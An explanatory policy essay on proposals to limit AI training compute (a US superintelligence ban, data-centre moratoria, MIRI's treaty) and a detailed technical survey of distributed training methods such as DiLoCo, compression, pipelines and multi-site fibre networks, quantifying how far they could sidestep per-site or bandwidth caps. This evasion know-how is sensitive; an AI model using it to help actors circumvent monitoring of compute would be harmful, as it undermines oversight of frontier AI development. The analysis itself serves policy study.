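When Sanders and Casar presented the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers. The next day Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors in the House, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence "on day 1" of the new Congress, though she has no leadership post on any committee. Both versions of the bill are still in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. A new version would normally need 60 votes to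 pass the Senate, and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto by President Trump.

### Limits on building data centres

Sanders had tried a different approach in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes a law on AI safety. A pause on grid approvals, like the one in Texas in August 2026, has a similar effect by restricting access to power.

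Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November, including about 33 restrictive ones that voters passed. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes the backlash to worries about electricity bills, noise and other local effects as well as to AI in general. So voters who reject a data centre in their town may not object to the same chips training the same model in the next county.

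A limit on construction or power does not limit training, because existing chips can keep running. Colossus 2 alone could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about eight days, at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation. A developer that needs more chips for training can move them from inference or rent them from another company. If the law allows upgrades, an operator can also install newer chips that do more arithmetic with the same electricity. Better training methods would continue to reduce the FLOP needed for a given result.

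Such limits would still slow the growth of the largest runs, because existing buildings have limited room and power for more chips. A national moratorium could push construction abroad, which is presumably why the March bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without AI safety laws.

### Forbidding people to join their chips

None of these limits on size or construction would by itself stop a developer from joining small clusters over a network. To restrict that, a government could ban training large models on chips in different places, or cap everyone's bandwidth, whatever they use it for.

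MIRI's treaty takes the narrower approach. It treats chips that work together as one cluster, and it forbids owners of small unmonitored stocks of chips from rotating them between sites to avoid monitoring or using them for banned training. The treaty also restricts research into decentralised training that would let developers work outside monitored sites. The technical body could ban such research outright, which would also ban funding, publishing and teaching it.

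Such a ban would still allow other distributed computing, such as universities pooling their computers to model the climate or volunteers lending theirs to simulate proteins. It would be hard to enforce because encrypted traffic between two buildings may carry gradients, backups or video, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Inspectors would usually need access to the chips or a tip from someone involved.

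The treaty also lets the technical body limit the bandwidth between chips at monitored sites. With the methods of 2025, training takes much more bandwidth than inference, so chips on slow cables could run models but could hardly train a large one. Training methods that need less communication between chips weaken this safeguard, which gives the drafters another reason to restrict research on them.

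A government that wanted to stop scattered training without inspecting chips would have to slow every connection that might carry it. Households would not notice a cap of 25 gigabits per second on all links, but cloud companies need faster links to copy customers' data between distant data centres, so that a fire in one does not destroy it. Some scientists also need faster links, including those at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which sends its collision data to computing centres around the world. Small nodes on ordinary internet connections could keep training, since they never come near the cap.

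A bandwidth cap low enough to affect those nodes would affect everyone else too. A full set of changes to INTELLECT-1's 10 billion parameters takes up 40 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second can send this in about an hour and a half, fast enough for training methods that exchange data only every few hours. A cap of 6 megabits per second would stretch this to 15 hours. The run would be slower but still possible, especially if the developer compressed the data. Under the same cap, a household could stream one high-definition film at a time and do little else. The cap would slow the training of larger models more, but their developers could transport the data on disks. A car that delivers DeepSeek-V3's 2.7-terabyte gradient in an hour moves data as fast as a 6-gigabit-per-second connection.

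These drawbacks help explain why even strong supporters of compute limits don't propose general bandwidth caps. Such caps would burden the ordinary users whom Scher and colleagues took care to spare, most of whom own no AI chips.

### Precedents and political obstacles

Supporters of a treaty point out that rival powers have limited dangerous technology before, sometimes by setting numerical limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of warships, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. International inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. The protocol against blinding lasers banned a weapon before armies had made much use of it.

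The history of arms control is less reassuring for an AI treaty that must not fail even once. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and propose stronger enforcement against countries that stay out. Chips are also harder to single out than warheads, because ordinary companies use them every day. The 1963 test ban may be the closest parallel to the problem of scattered training. Its negotiators left out underground tests because they were hard to detect, and an AI treaty could leave out small clusters for the same reason.

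The US government opposes mandatory limits. President Trump's administration sees AI as a race against China, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing before new models are released, though it includes some measures against national security risks. Competition with China is a serious objection to a purely national pause. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They propose binding both countries at once. The objection applies more strongly to the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause American development first and direct the government to seek international agreements.

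Some industry leaders have made their support conditional in the same way. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the September bill without that condition.

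China's willingness is even less certain. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They expect this to change once leaders understand the risk, and the treaty depends on that prediction being right. In September 2026 all members of the G20, including China, endorsed principles that advise against new regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast. MIRI's technical body and the department in the Sanders–Casar bill would both be such regulators. But the principles are about managing innovation, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing would answer a serious American offer of a mutual halt.

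Critics also object to the lost benefits. After Ansari's post, a user who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because AI medical research might save his life. MIRI's treaty permits research on specific applications, including drug discovery, and lets existing models keep running. People would keep much of what they use today but lose whatever better general-purpose models would have contributed to medicine or the economy. The drafters accept that loss because they think those models could kill everyone.

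Gathering chips in a few places also gives power to whoever controls those places. Under MIRI's treaty, a French university wanting to train a model with 5e22 FLOP would need the consent of both an American and a Chinese inspector. The American and Chinese governments could also disable chips in other countries if the technical body required the mechanism for doing so. Scher and colleagues reply that the Council can admit more members, that private companies would keep their data centres, and that unrestricted AI could itself concentrate power to an extreme degree. They also allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, though they concede that other members might find this unfair.

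## How one training run is split between distant machines

A developer who cannot build one large cluster can try to join many small ones over a network, but the links between them are far slower than those inside a data centre. Engineers can make the machines exchange less data, exchange it less often, or keep computing while the data travels. They can also put different parts of the model on different machines. These methods all reduce the time the machines spend waiting for the network, but most also make the model learn less from each operation.

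### The cost of one exchange

Most of the methods start from data parallelism, in which every node holds a full copy of the model, computes a gradient from its own share of the batch, and averages it with the other nodes' gradients before each update. The result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch, so splitting the work doesn't reduce how much the model learns from each batch, and the efficiency factor is 1. Plain data parallelism loses time only because the nodes wait for the gradient exchange.

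The nodes usually compute the average by passing data round a ring. Each node cuts its gradient into as many pieces as there are nodes. The pieces travel round the ring, and each node adds its own numbers to a piece before passing it on. A second trip delivers the finished sums to everyone. For C nodes, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, put the traffic on each link at 2 × (C − 1) ÷ C times the size of the gradient. With many nodes this is close to twice the size, so:

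**exchange time = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth**

A thousand nodes therefore need about as long as ten to complete the exchange, but they must all wait for the slowest link. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single failed link can also force the nodes to repeat the exchange.

For DeepSeek-V3 at 32 bits per parameter, the formula gives 43 trillion bits per exchange. On a home connection of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take 8.3 days, and all 235,000 would take about 5,300 years, which is the source of the rounded figure of 5,000 years. Epoch AI calculates that keeping each exchange under ten minutes on such a connection would limit a developer to a model of about 600 million parameters.

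### Exchanging less often

The most effective remedy is to let each node make many updates alone before it exchanges anything. In local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of updating a model batch by batch), the nodes then average their parameters. Exchanging every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the data they send by a factor of 500. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and their average is usually worse than a single model trained on all the data.

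DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces this loss by changing how the nodes combine their results. Each node calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange. The nodes average these movements and treat the average as one large gradient. A second update rule applies it to the shared model with momentum, which carries part of the earlier movement into the next update. All nodes then continue training from the new shared model.

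In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight nodes and 500 local steps between exchanges. They measured perplexity, where a score of 15 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a pick from 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism with the same total compute reached 15.30, and a single node with an eighth of the compute reached 16.23. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

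By these figures, cutting communication 500-fold did not make the model worse, but the model was tiny and the nodes started from a copy already trained for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way (starting from scratch made perplexity about 0.1 worse). Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found a much larger loss in quality when they trained a model ten times larger from scratch on eight nodes. They also simulated what share of the time chips would spend computing when connections are slow.

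| Steps between exchanges | Perplexity after 10 billion tokens | Time spent computing at 100 Mbit/s | Time spent computing at 200 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (data parallelism) | 17.5 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 18.7 | 36% | 53% |
| 500 | 22.7 | 74% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 28.2 | 85% | 92% |

Increasing the local steps from 100 to 500 roughly doubles the computing time at 100 megabits per second, but the resulting model is far worse. This is probably partly because the runs were short. Training on ten billion tokens takes about 19,000 updates, so the nodes with 1,000 local steps exchanged results only 19 times, compared with 128 times in the 2023 experiment. With 100 local steps, the gap to ordinary training shrank from 6.4% to 4.5% when the run was three times longer.

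Researchers disagree about whether larger models tolerate long intervals better. In Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues' tests, 1,000 local steps did little harm to a model with 160 million parameters but clearly harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) found instead that larger models lost less at intervals of up to 300 steps. They adjusted the strength of the shared update to each interval, while Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues kept the 2023 settings throughout. This difference may explain much of the disagreement, but neither group tested 500 local steps on a model anywhere near the size of DeepSeek-V3.

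The number of nodes also affects how well a model trains. Charles and colleagues trained models with 30 local steps and compared their loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce, with that of ordinary training. With eight nodes, loss was 3.9% higher for a model of 35 million parameters and 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two nodes, loss was slightly lower for models of 2.4 billion parameters and more. Small differences in loss matter because, on Charles and colleagues' scaling curve for ordinary training, reducing loss by 1% takes a larger model and over a fifth more compute.

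The comparison also makes DiLoCo look slightly better than it should. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo's second update rule improves training even on a single node, which has no other nodes to exchange updates with, so a developer with one large cluster could use the rule too. With single-node DiLoCo as the baseline, the loss with eight nodes at 2.4 billion parameters is 1.5% higher instead of 1.1%.

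Synchronizing less often greatly reduces the bandwidth needed between sites. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size and calculated how fast the links between sites would have to be for the chips to spend half their time computing. Ordinary data parallelism needs 324 gigabits per second. Training with 100 local steps between synchronizations needs 4.3 gigabits per second, and training with 300 needs 1.7, which some office connections can provide.

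### Sending fewer bits

Nodes can also compress what they send. The simplest way is to round each number to fewer bits (quantisation). In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) cut each number from 32 bits to 4, with one bit for the sign and three for the size. Four bits used this way can represent only a few powers of two, but they found no loss of quality in models with up to a billion parameters. The nodes still used 32 bits when adding up the numbers they received. Rounding probably does little harm because the errors from different nodes and different exchanges partly cancel out.

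Nodes can also send only some of the numbers and treat the rest as zero (sparsification). A node can pick the largest changes or a random selection. In the same experiments, sparsification did significantly worse than rounding, and random selection did worst. But if a node picks the largest changes, it also has to send the position of each parameter it picked. In a model with 671 billion parameters, each position takes 40 bits, ten times as much as a 4-bit value. And since each node picks different parameters, the nodes cannot easily add up their selections in a ring. Random selection avoids both problems, because the nodes can agree in advance on a rule that produces the same selection everywhere.

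Error feedback makes both kinds of compression less harmful. Each node stores the difference between the change it computed and the change it sent, and adds this to the next change it computes. Suppose a node must round what it sends to a whole number, and a parameter should move by 0.3 in each round. Without error feedback, the node would send 0 every time and the parameter would never move. With it, the node sends 0 in the first round and keeps 0.3. In the next round it has 0.6, sends 1 and carries over −0.4. Over many rounds the parameter moves by the right amount, but with a delay. Each node needs memory for one more number per parameter.

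Developers can combine compression with local steps. Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters using several methods that each cut traffic about 500-fold, and compared them with ordinary training, which had a loss of 4.06 after 4,000 steps. Their own method, with 125 local steps and 4-bit numbers, reached 4.27. OpenDiLoCo, an open-source version of DiLoCo, reached 5.37 with 500 local steps, and CocktailSGD, which relies on compression alone, reached 5.79. The comparison puts OpenDiLoCo at a disadvantage because its nodes exchanged results only eight times in so short a run. Still, the results suggest that combining moderate compression with a moderate number of local steps harms training less than taking either one to an extreme.

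### Computing during the exchange

In plain DiLoCo, the chips sit idle during each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo, from the 2025 paper by Douillard and colleagues, avoids most of this idle time by dividing the model into groups of layers and exchanging each group on its own schedule. With 100 local steps and two groups, for example, the nodes exchange one group after steps 100 and 200 and the other after steps 150 and 250. The nodes send the same total amount of data, but in smaller portions. For a model with 24 layers in groups of three, the peak load on the network is an eighth of plain DiLoCo's.

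The nodes also keep training while a group of layers is in transit. The average is slightly out of date when it arrives, because each node has since changed its own version of those layers, so the node mixes the two, for instance half and half. In tests on a model with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%.

Douillard and colleagues added 4-bit numbers and 100 local steps, and trained a billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens while sending 1.1 terabytes between the nodes. Ordinary data parallelism sent 441 terabytes and reached almost the same loss (2.67, against 2.66 for their method). They calculated that over a link of 1 gigabit per second, ordinary training would take 109 hours and theirs 53 minutes, compared with 40 minutes on a network of unlimited speed. But they used only two nodes, which is the easiest case for any method of this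 kind.

Longer delays save more time but make the model worse. Qi and colleagues let each exchange run during the whole next round of local steps. In a model with 107 billion parameters, this raised throughput by 70% but also increased the loss from 4.15 to 4.20. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues tried a variant in which each node continues training from its own latest version and applies its next changes to the shared average when it arrives. At 200 megabits per second and 100 local steps, their simulated chips were busy 100% of the time instead of 53%. They estimate that a run of a trillion tokens would take 16 weeks instead of 29, but perplexity in their tests was about 4% higher than with plain DiLoCo.

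### The 5,000-year example with these savings

With 500 local steps, the 235,000 exchanges for DeepSeek-V3 fall to 470. With 4-bit numbers, each exchange takes an eighth of the time.

| Method | One exchange at 60 Mbit/s | Number of exchanges | Total at 60 Mbit/s | Total at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 32-bit | 8.3 days | 235,000 | 5,300 years | 320 years |
| 500 local steps, 32-bit | 8.3 days | 470 | 11 years | 8 months |
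| 500 local steps, 4-bit | 25 hours | 470 | 16 months | 29 days |

Communication time on a home connection has fallen from 5,300 years to a little over a year. Exchanging data in parts while the chips compute would not shorten these times, but the run could then take only as long as the slower of communication and computation.

The table leaves out the loss in learning. If the split run has an efficiency factor of 0.5 and the developer makes up for it with twice as many updates, the number of exchanges doubles and 16 months become 32. Experiments so far give no reliable factor for this combination of model size, interval and compression.

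It also leaves out memory. DiLoCo requires every node to hold the whole model. At about 16 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 10,700 gigabytes, the memory of 134 H100s, which is more than eight times what MIRI's treaty would allow in an unregistered node. DiLoCo also stores two numbers per parameter, for the last shared model and its momentum. Streaming DiLoCo can keep these in a server's ordinary memory and load a few layers at a time, so a 100-billion-parameter model needs only about 2% more memory on the chips.

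A node that large hardly needs to be linked to others over home connections. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 134 H100s could complete DeepSeek-V3's 3e24 FLOP alone in about 17 months. A second node could still help, at best halving that time, because with only two nodes each link carries half the data the formula assumes. A third would make the run longer than with two, because exchanging data would take more time than computing. With links of 1 gigabit per second, about 18 such nodes could finish in a month, assuming no loss in learning efficiency. So local steps make medium-sized data centres with good connections useful for training a model of this size, but not home computers.

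### Splitting the model itself

In pipeline parallelism, each node holds only a few of the model's layers, so no node has to hold the whole model. Each node sends its intermediate results (activations) to the next, and after the last layer, gradients travel back through the same nodes in reverse order. To keep the nodes busy, the developer cuts each batch into small portions, so that the second node can work on one portion while the first starts on the next. Some nodes still sit idle at the beginning and end of each batch, when part of the pipeline is empty.

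The traffic depends on the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token between layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had a width of 12,288. A node in the middle of the pipeline sends that many numbers forward and as many back for every token. At 16 bits each, a 60-megabit connection can handle about 150 tokens per second. Local steps do not reduce this traffic, because each layer needs the output of the one before it. To process DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens in a year, a developer would need about 3,000 such pipelines running in parallel. According to Epoch AI, the start-up Pluralis has trained models in which the numbers sent between layers take up to 100 times less space. If that worked equally well at this scale, about 30 pipelines would be enough.

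Slow links delay the training of larger models relatively less. In a simplified pipeline, each node multiplies two n-by-n tables of numbers and sends on the result. The multiplication takes about n³ operations, but the result has only n² numbers. Doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by eight and the traffic by four, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the square-cube law and reports measurements of it on Nvidia V100 chips, one per server, with links of 500 megabits per second.

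| Model | Chips busy, no added delay | Chips busy, 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Small (the base version of BERT) | 18% | 3% |
| Medium (width 4,096) | 32% | 15% |
| Layers of GPT-3's size (width 12,288) | 82% | 60% |

A delay of 100 milliseconds is typical of links between continents. The figures would be worse today, because an H100 finishes its arithmetic several times faster than a V100 and would spend a larger share of its time waiting. The same researchers saw this effect in another test with compressed activations, where a pipeline of slow T4 chips ran at 92% of the speed it would have had on a perfect network, and a pipeline of faster A100s ran at only 66% of its own.

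A fixed pipeline also stops when any node in it fails. In SWARM, Ryabinin and colleagues' method, several nodes hold the same layers, and each node can send its results to any node that holds the next layers. Faster nodes get more work, and nodes switch to layers that have fallen behind. In a simulation based on 32 hours of records from unreliable cloud servers, moving nodes between layers every five minutes kept throughput at 96% of the best possible level. Without these moves, throughput averaged 83% overall and only 45% in the last hour.

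Qi and colleagues combined pipelines with local steps, compression and overlapping exchanges to train a 107-billion-parameter model. They used 160 A800 chips in one place and slowed the connections for data parallelism to 1 gigabit per second. Their method processed 3,728 tokens per second, 357 times as many as ordinary data parallelism over the same links. OpenDiLoCo ran out of memory in the same test.

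That factor is large more because the ordinary method is so slow on slow links than because the new one is fast. At the new method's 3,728 tokens per second, the chips did useful arithmetic at about 5% of their maximum speed, and a trillion tokens would take eight and a half years. Its loss after 4,000 steps was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for the ordinary method. Qi and colleagues call the difference negligible, but it makes perplexity about 35% higher. Most of the difference comes from compression and overlap. Without compression, the loss was 4.02, but training ran at less than a third of the speed.

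### Why reinforcement learning splits more easily

Reinforcement learning avoids much of this trouble because most of its work is producing attempts at tasks. A node that does this needs a copy of the model and a list of tasks. It does not have to wait for other nodes, and it sends back only text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is roughly 40 kilobytes, which a home connection uploads in a few thousandths of a second.

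Epoch AI expects producing attempts to take more chip-hours than computing gradients, even though gradients require more arithmetic per token. The model writes attempts one token at a time, and the chip spends much of its time reading the parameters from memory again for each token.

The heavier traffic goes to the nodes, which need new parameters as the model changes. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and sending it at 60 megabits per second takes almost two and a half hours. To avoid often standing idle while they wait for a new version, nodes in asynchronous reinforcement learning keep working with a copy that is a few updates old. The machines that update the model must then process each attempt again with the current parameters, which takes some extra compute. If the copies become too old, the attempts no longer show what the current model would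 do, so a slow enough connection still limits how fast the model can improve.

Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Its software also discarded groups in which every attempt scored the same, since equal scores don't show which attempts were better. The scattered nodes therefore had to generate more attempts for each update, which increased their share of the work. They did the part of the training that is easy to scatter, and used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

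Nodes that only produce attempts also need less memory. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so a node within MIRI's limit of 1,280 gigabytes could run the model but would not have enough memory to train it. Updating the model still requires either machines with enough memory for training and fast links between them, or one of the slower methods above. The developer also needs a pretrained model to start from.

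## How much slower training is across large data centres joined by fibre

If a government limited the size of each data centre but let companies build as many as they liked and join them with their own fibre, a large company would lose very little training speed. Epoch AI has designed a training run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's that would take at most 5% longer across 23 sites than on one campus. Nvidia measured a speed loss of about 4% when training across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

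### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Hardly any place in the United States could supply 10 gigawatts to one campus, so the design draws on spare capacity at the many gas power plants that run only when demand peaks. Epoch AI picked 23 of them in the eastern half of the country, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data centre near each one, with a 4,800 km ring of fibre joining the sites. These particular plants might not be available, so the list shows only that spare power exists in blocks of this size.

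Together the sites could run about 51,000 racks of 72 Nvidia chips, or some 9 million H100-equivalents. At 30% utilisation they would perform 5e28 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI assumes that all of it goes into pretraining a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. Only 4 trillion parameters are used for each token, so training takes 6 × 4 trillion × 2,000 trillion, or about 5e28 FLOP. Epoch AI deliberately chose a hard case, since a real developer would use much of the compute for reinforcement learning and generating training data, which are easier to split between sites.

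The sites use plain data parallelism, and each site's share of a batch is proportional to its computing power. Training is therefore slower than on a single campus only because of the time spent waiting.

The waiting matters less the longer the chips compute between exchanges. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, more text barely improves the gradient. Published experiments suggest that this size grows with the square root of the amount of training text, and Epoch AI extrapolates to 1.1 billion tokens for this run. At that size, the model needs about 1.8 million updates, and finishing them in 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds for each. To keep the delay under 5%, the sites have to complete each exchange within about 250 milliseconds.

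Light in glass fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. Switches add less than a millisecond in all, which leaves about 225 of the 250 milliseconds for sending the data. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). The sites send data round the ring in both directions at once, so each link carries about one gradient each way instead of two one way. A link of 6 petabits per second takes about 190 milliseconds to do this, and the whole exchange takes about 220.

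Adding 220 milliseconds to every 4.8-second batch lengthens a 100-day run by about four and a half days, which is within Epoch AI's limit of five. This assumes the chips stop computing during each exchange. In practice, they could send the gradients for the model's last layers while still computing those for the earlier ones, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Building that capacity on land would cost $410 million, about half a percent of the $90 billion it would cost to build the data centres, which excludes another $150 billion for the racks of chips. Fibre for the ring would cost $290 million, at about $60,000 per kilometre, mostly for digging, and the switches would cost $120 million.

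### What changes with smaller sites

A stricter limit would force the company to use more, smaller sites. The table extends Epoch AI's calculation to 100 and 500 sites, with the same total power and model. It assumes the sites lie in the same region, so the length of a ring through all of them grows roughly with the square root of their number.

| Sites | Power of each | H100-equivalents in each | One exchange | Added to 100 days | Cost of network |
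|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 430 MW on average | 400,000 | 0.22 s | 4.5 days | $0.4 billion |
| 100 | 100 MW | 93,000 | 0.25 s | 5 days | $1.1 billion |
| 500 | 20 MW | 19,000 | 0.9 s | 19 days | $1.9 billion |

Going from 23 sites to 100 barely slows training. Beyond 100 sites, the exchange slows down because each site still has to pass on the whole gradient, however few chips it has, but has fewer racks and therefore fewer network ports. A site below about 80 megawatts has too few ports for two links of 6 petabits per second. The last row is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that each site uses all its ports for the ring and none for traffic between its own racks.

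Memory sets a harder limit on how small each site can be. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs about 1,150 terabytes of memory, which takes about 86 racks, or a 17-megawatt site. A company with smaller sites would have to split the model itself across sites or train a smaller one. Epoch AI expects that training across a thousand or more sites would need different methods, and sees little benefit in data centres that small, "except perhaps for concealing them".

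The design depends even more on the batch size. With batches of 63 million tokens, the largest used for DeepSeek-V3, the chips would compute for only 0.27 seconds between exchanges, and the run would take about 80 days longer. Faster links could cut the extra time to about nine days but no further, because of the 24-millisecond delay. But such small batches are unlikely to be the best choice for training on so much more text than DeepSeek-V3 used. Scaling up DeepSeek-V3's batch by the square-root rule gives about 730 million tokens, which would add about seven days, so Epoch AI's figure is plausible.

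Dedicated fibre is essential for this method. On an office connection of 10 gigabits per second, one exchange would take 32 hours.

Epoch AI also assumes that engineers have solved how to coordinate the chips within each site. In a run this large, moving data between chips may be a bottleneck even on a single campus, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that the best specialised links would delay this bottleneck until runs reach about 1e30 FLOP. Any time lost this way would lengthen the run whether or not it was split between sites, so it isn't part of the slowdown from splitting.

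### Training across sites in practice

Google has split training between buildings for years. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, though it is unclear how many or how far apart. For Gemini 2.5, Google used data parallelism across several buildings near each other. Epoch AI guesses there were two to four.

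The clearest measurement over a long distance comes from Nvidia, which trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips, first in one data centre in Chicago and then with the chips split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. The chips at each site combined their gradients and sent only the result over the long link, in pieces, while they kept computing. Utilisation fell from 51% to 49%, and the split run kept over 96% of the single-site speed. At that rate, a 100-day run would take about 104 days. Nvidia sells the equipment and chose the conditions, and two sites are easier to coordinate than 23, but the result is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

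Microsoft is building for training across sites on a much larger scale. In November 2025 it announced that it had linked new data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart (GeekWire, *What is an AI superfactory?*). Each is designed for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager at the company describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". But Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the network also lets the company move different kinds of work between sites, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production, so the link does not prove that both sites pretrain the same model.

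Google made the largest claim so far in April 2026, when it introduced a network called Virgo with its eighth generation of AI chips. Google Cloud says it can connect 134,000 of these chips in one data centre and more than a million across several sites in one training cluster. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google promises "near-linear scaling" up to a million chips, meaning that doubling the chips would almost double the speed. Nvidia's test was much smaller, but it is better evidence of how much speed is actually lost because it compared the same model at one site and across two, while Google describes what its system can do.

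### Decoupled DiLoCo

Ordinary DiLoCo makes the sites wait for each other less often, but one failure can still stop them all. In April 2026 Google published Decoupled DiLoCo, a version that lets each site keep training without the others.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divide the chips into groups called learners. As in Streaming DiLoCo, the learners exchange the model in parts while they keep training. After every step, each learner sends one of the model's 24 fragments to a central program running on ordinary processors. The program combines the versions it receives, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text, and sends back the result. It can go ahead with a fragment from a single learner, but waits briefly for others if there is time. After a long time offline, a learner copies the current model from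 another learner before it rejoins.

The table compares models trained this way with eight learners to models trained with ordinary data parallelism. The scores are averages over seven text tests and seven image tests.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, ordinary | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
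| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The text scores are practically equal, and the image scores are slightly lower at every size. When trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on both with Decoupled DiLoCo. Results were also close for two mixture-of-experts models, which use 2.8 and 3.8 billion parameters per token. But benchmark scores are too noisy to yield an efficiency factor, since they may barely reflect a difference in loss that would take a fifth more compute to make up. Quality fell slightly when the researchers used 16 learners. Nobody has shown that the method works equally well for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which is about 75 times larger than the largest model in the table.

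In a simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model, eight data centres and one second of computing per step, ordinary training needed links of 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 if the learners rounded each number they sent to 4 bits. In a separate test, rounding to 4 bits increased the loss by only 0.09%, while rounding to 2 bits increased it by 32%.

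Google also ran a real test across the United States, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was "more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization methods". That comparison is with ordinary data parallelism over the same regions and slow links, where the chips spent nearly all their time waiting, not with training on one cluster. The scattered run was about as fast as Decoupled DiLoCo in a single data centre.

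The fairest comparison would have been with ordinary training over fast, dedicated links, as in Nvidia's test, where there was almost no room for improvement. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call their own comparison "somewhat contrived" because a large project would reserve enough bandwidth in advance. Their test still shows that a company can train a small model across a continent without building a network for it.

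The method also copes well with broken hardware. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds. If every failure stopped the whole run, the chips would spend only 27% of their time on useful work. Software that drops the affected group of chips and continues with the rest raised this to 58%, and Decoupled DiLoCo raised it to 88%. With 150,000 chips, the figure was 88% for the software that drops groups and 98% for Decoupled DiLoCo. At such sizes, a run made up of independent parts could finish sooner than a tightly connected one. But a company could use the same method on a single huge campus, so this is not an advantage of having many sites.

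Decoupled DiLoCo also makes it easier to use whatever chips are available. In one test, learners on two generations of Google's chips trained a model together without loss of quality, although some ran at least 18% slower than others. In another, temporarily raising the number of learners from 4 to 16 shortened the run by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary training with the same extra chips.

### What this means for a limit on each site

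A limit of about 100,000 H100-equivalents per site would hardly slow a company that can afford the chips for a 10-gigawatt run. By the calculation above, the company would lose five days in a hundred and spend about 1% more on construction. The limit might suit some companies, because requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months and smaller sites can use spare capacity in more places. It would mainly hurt owners of existing campuses above the limit, who would have to move their chips.

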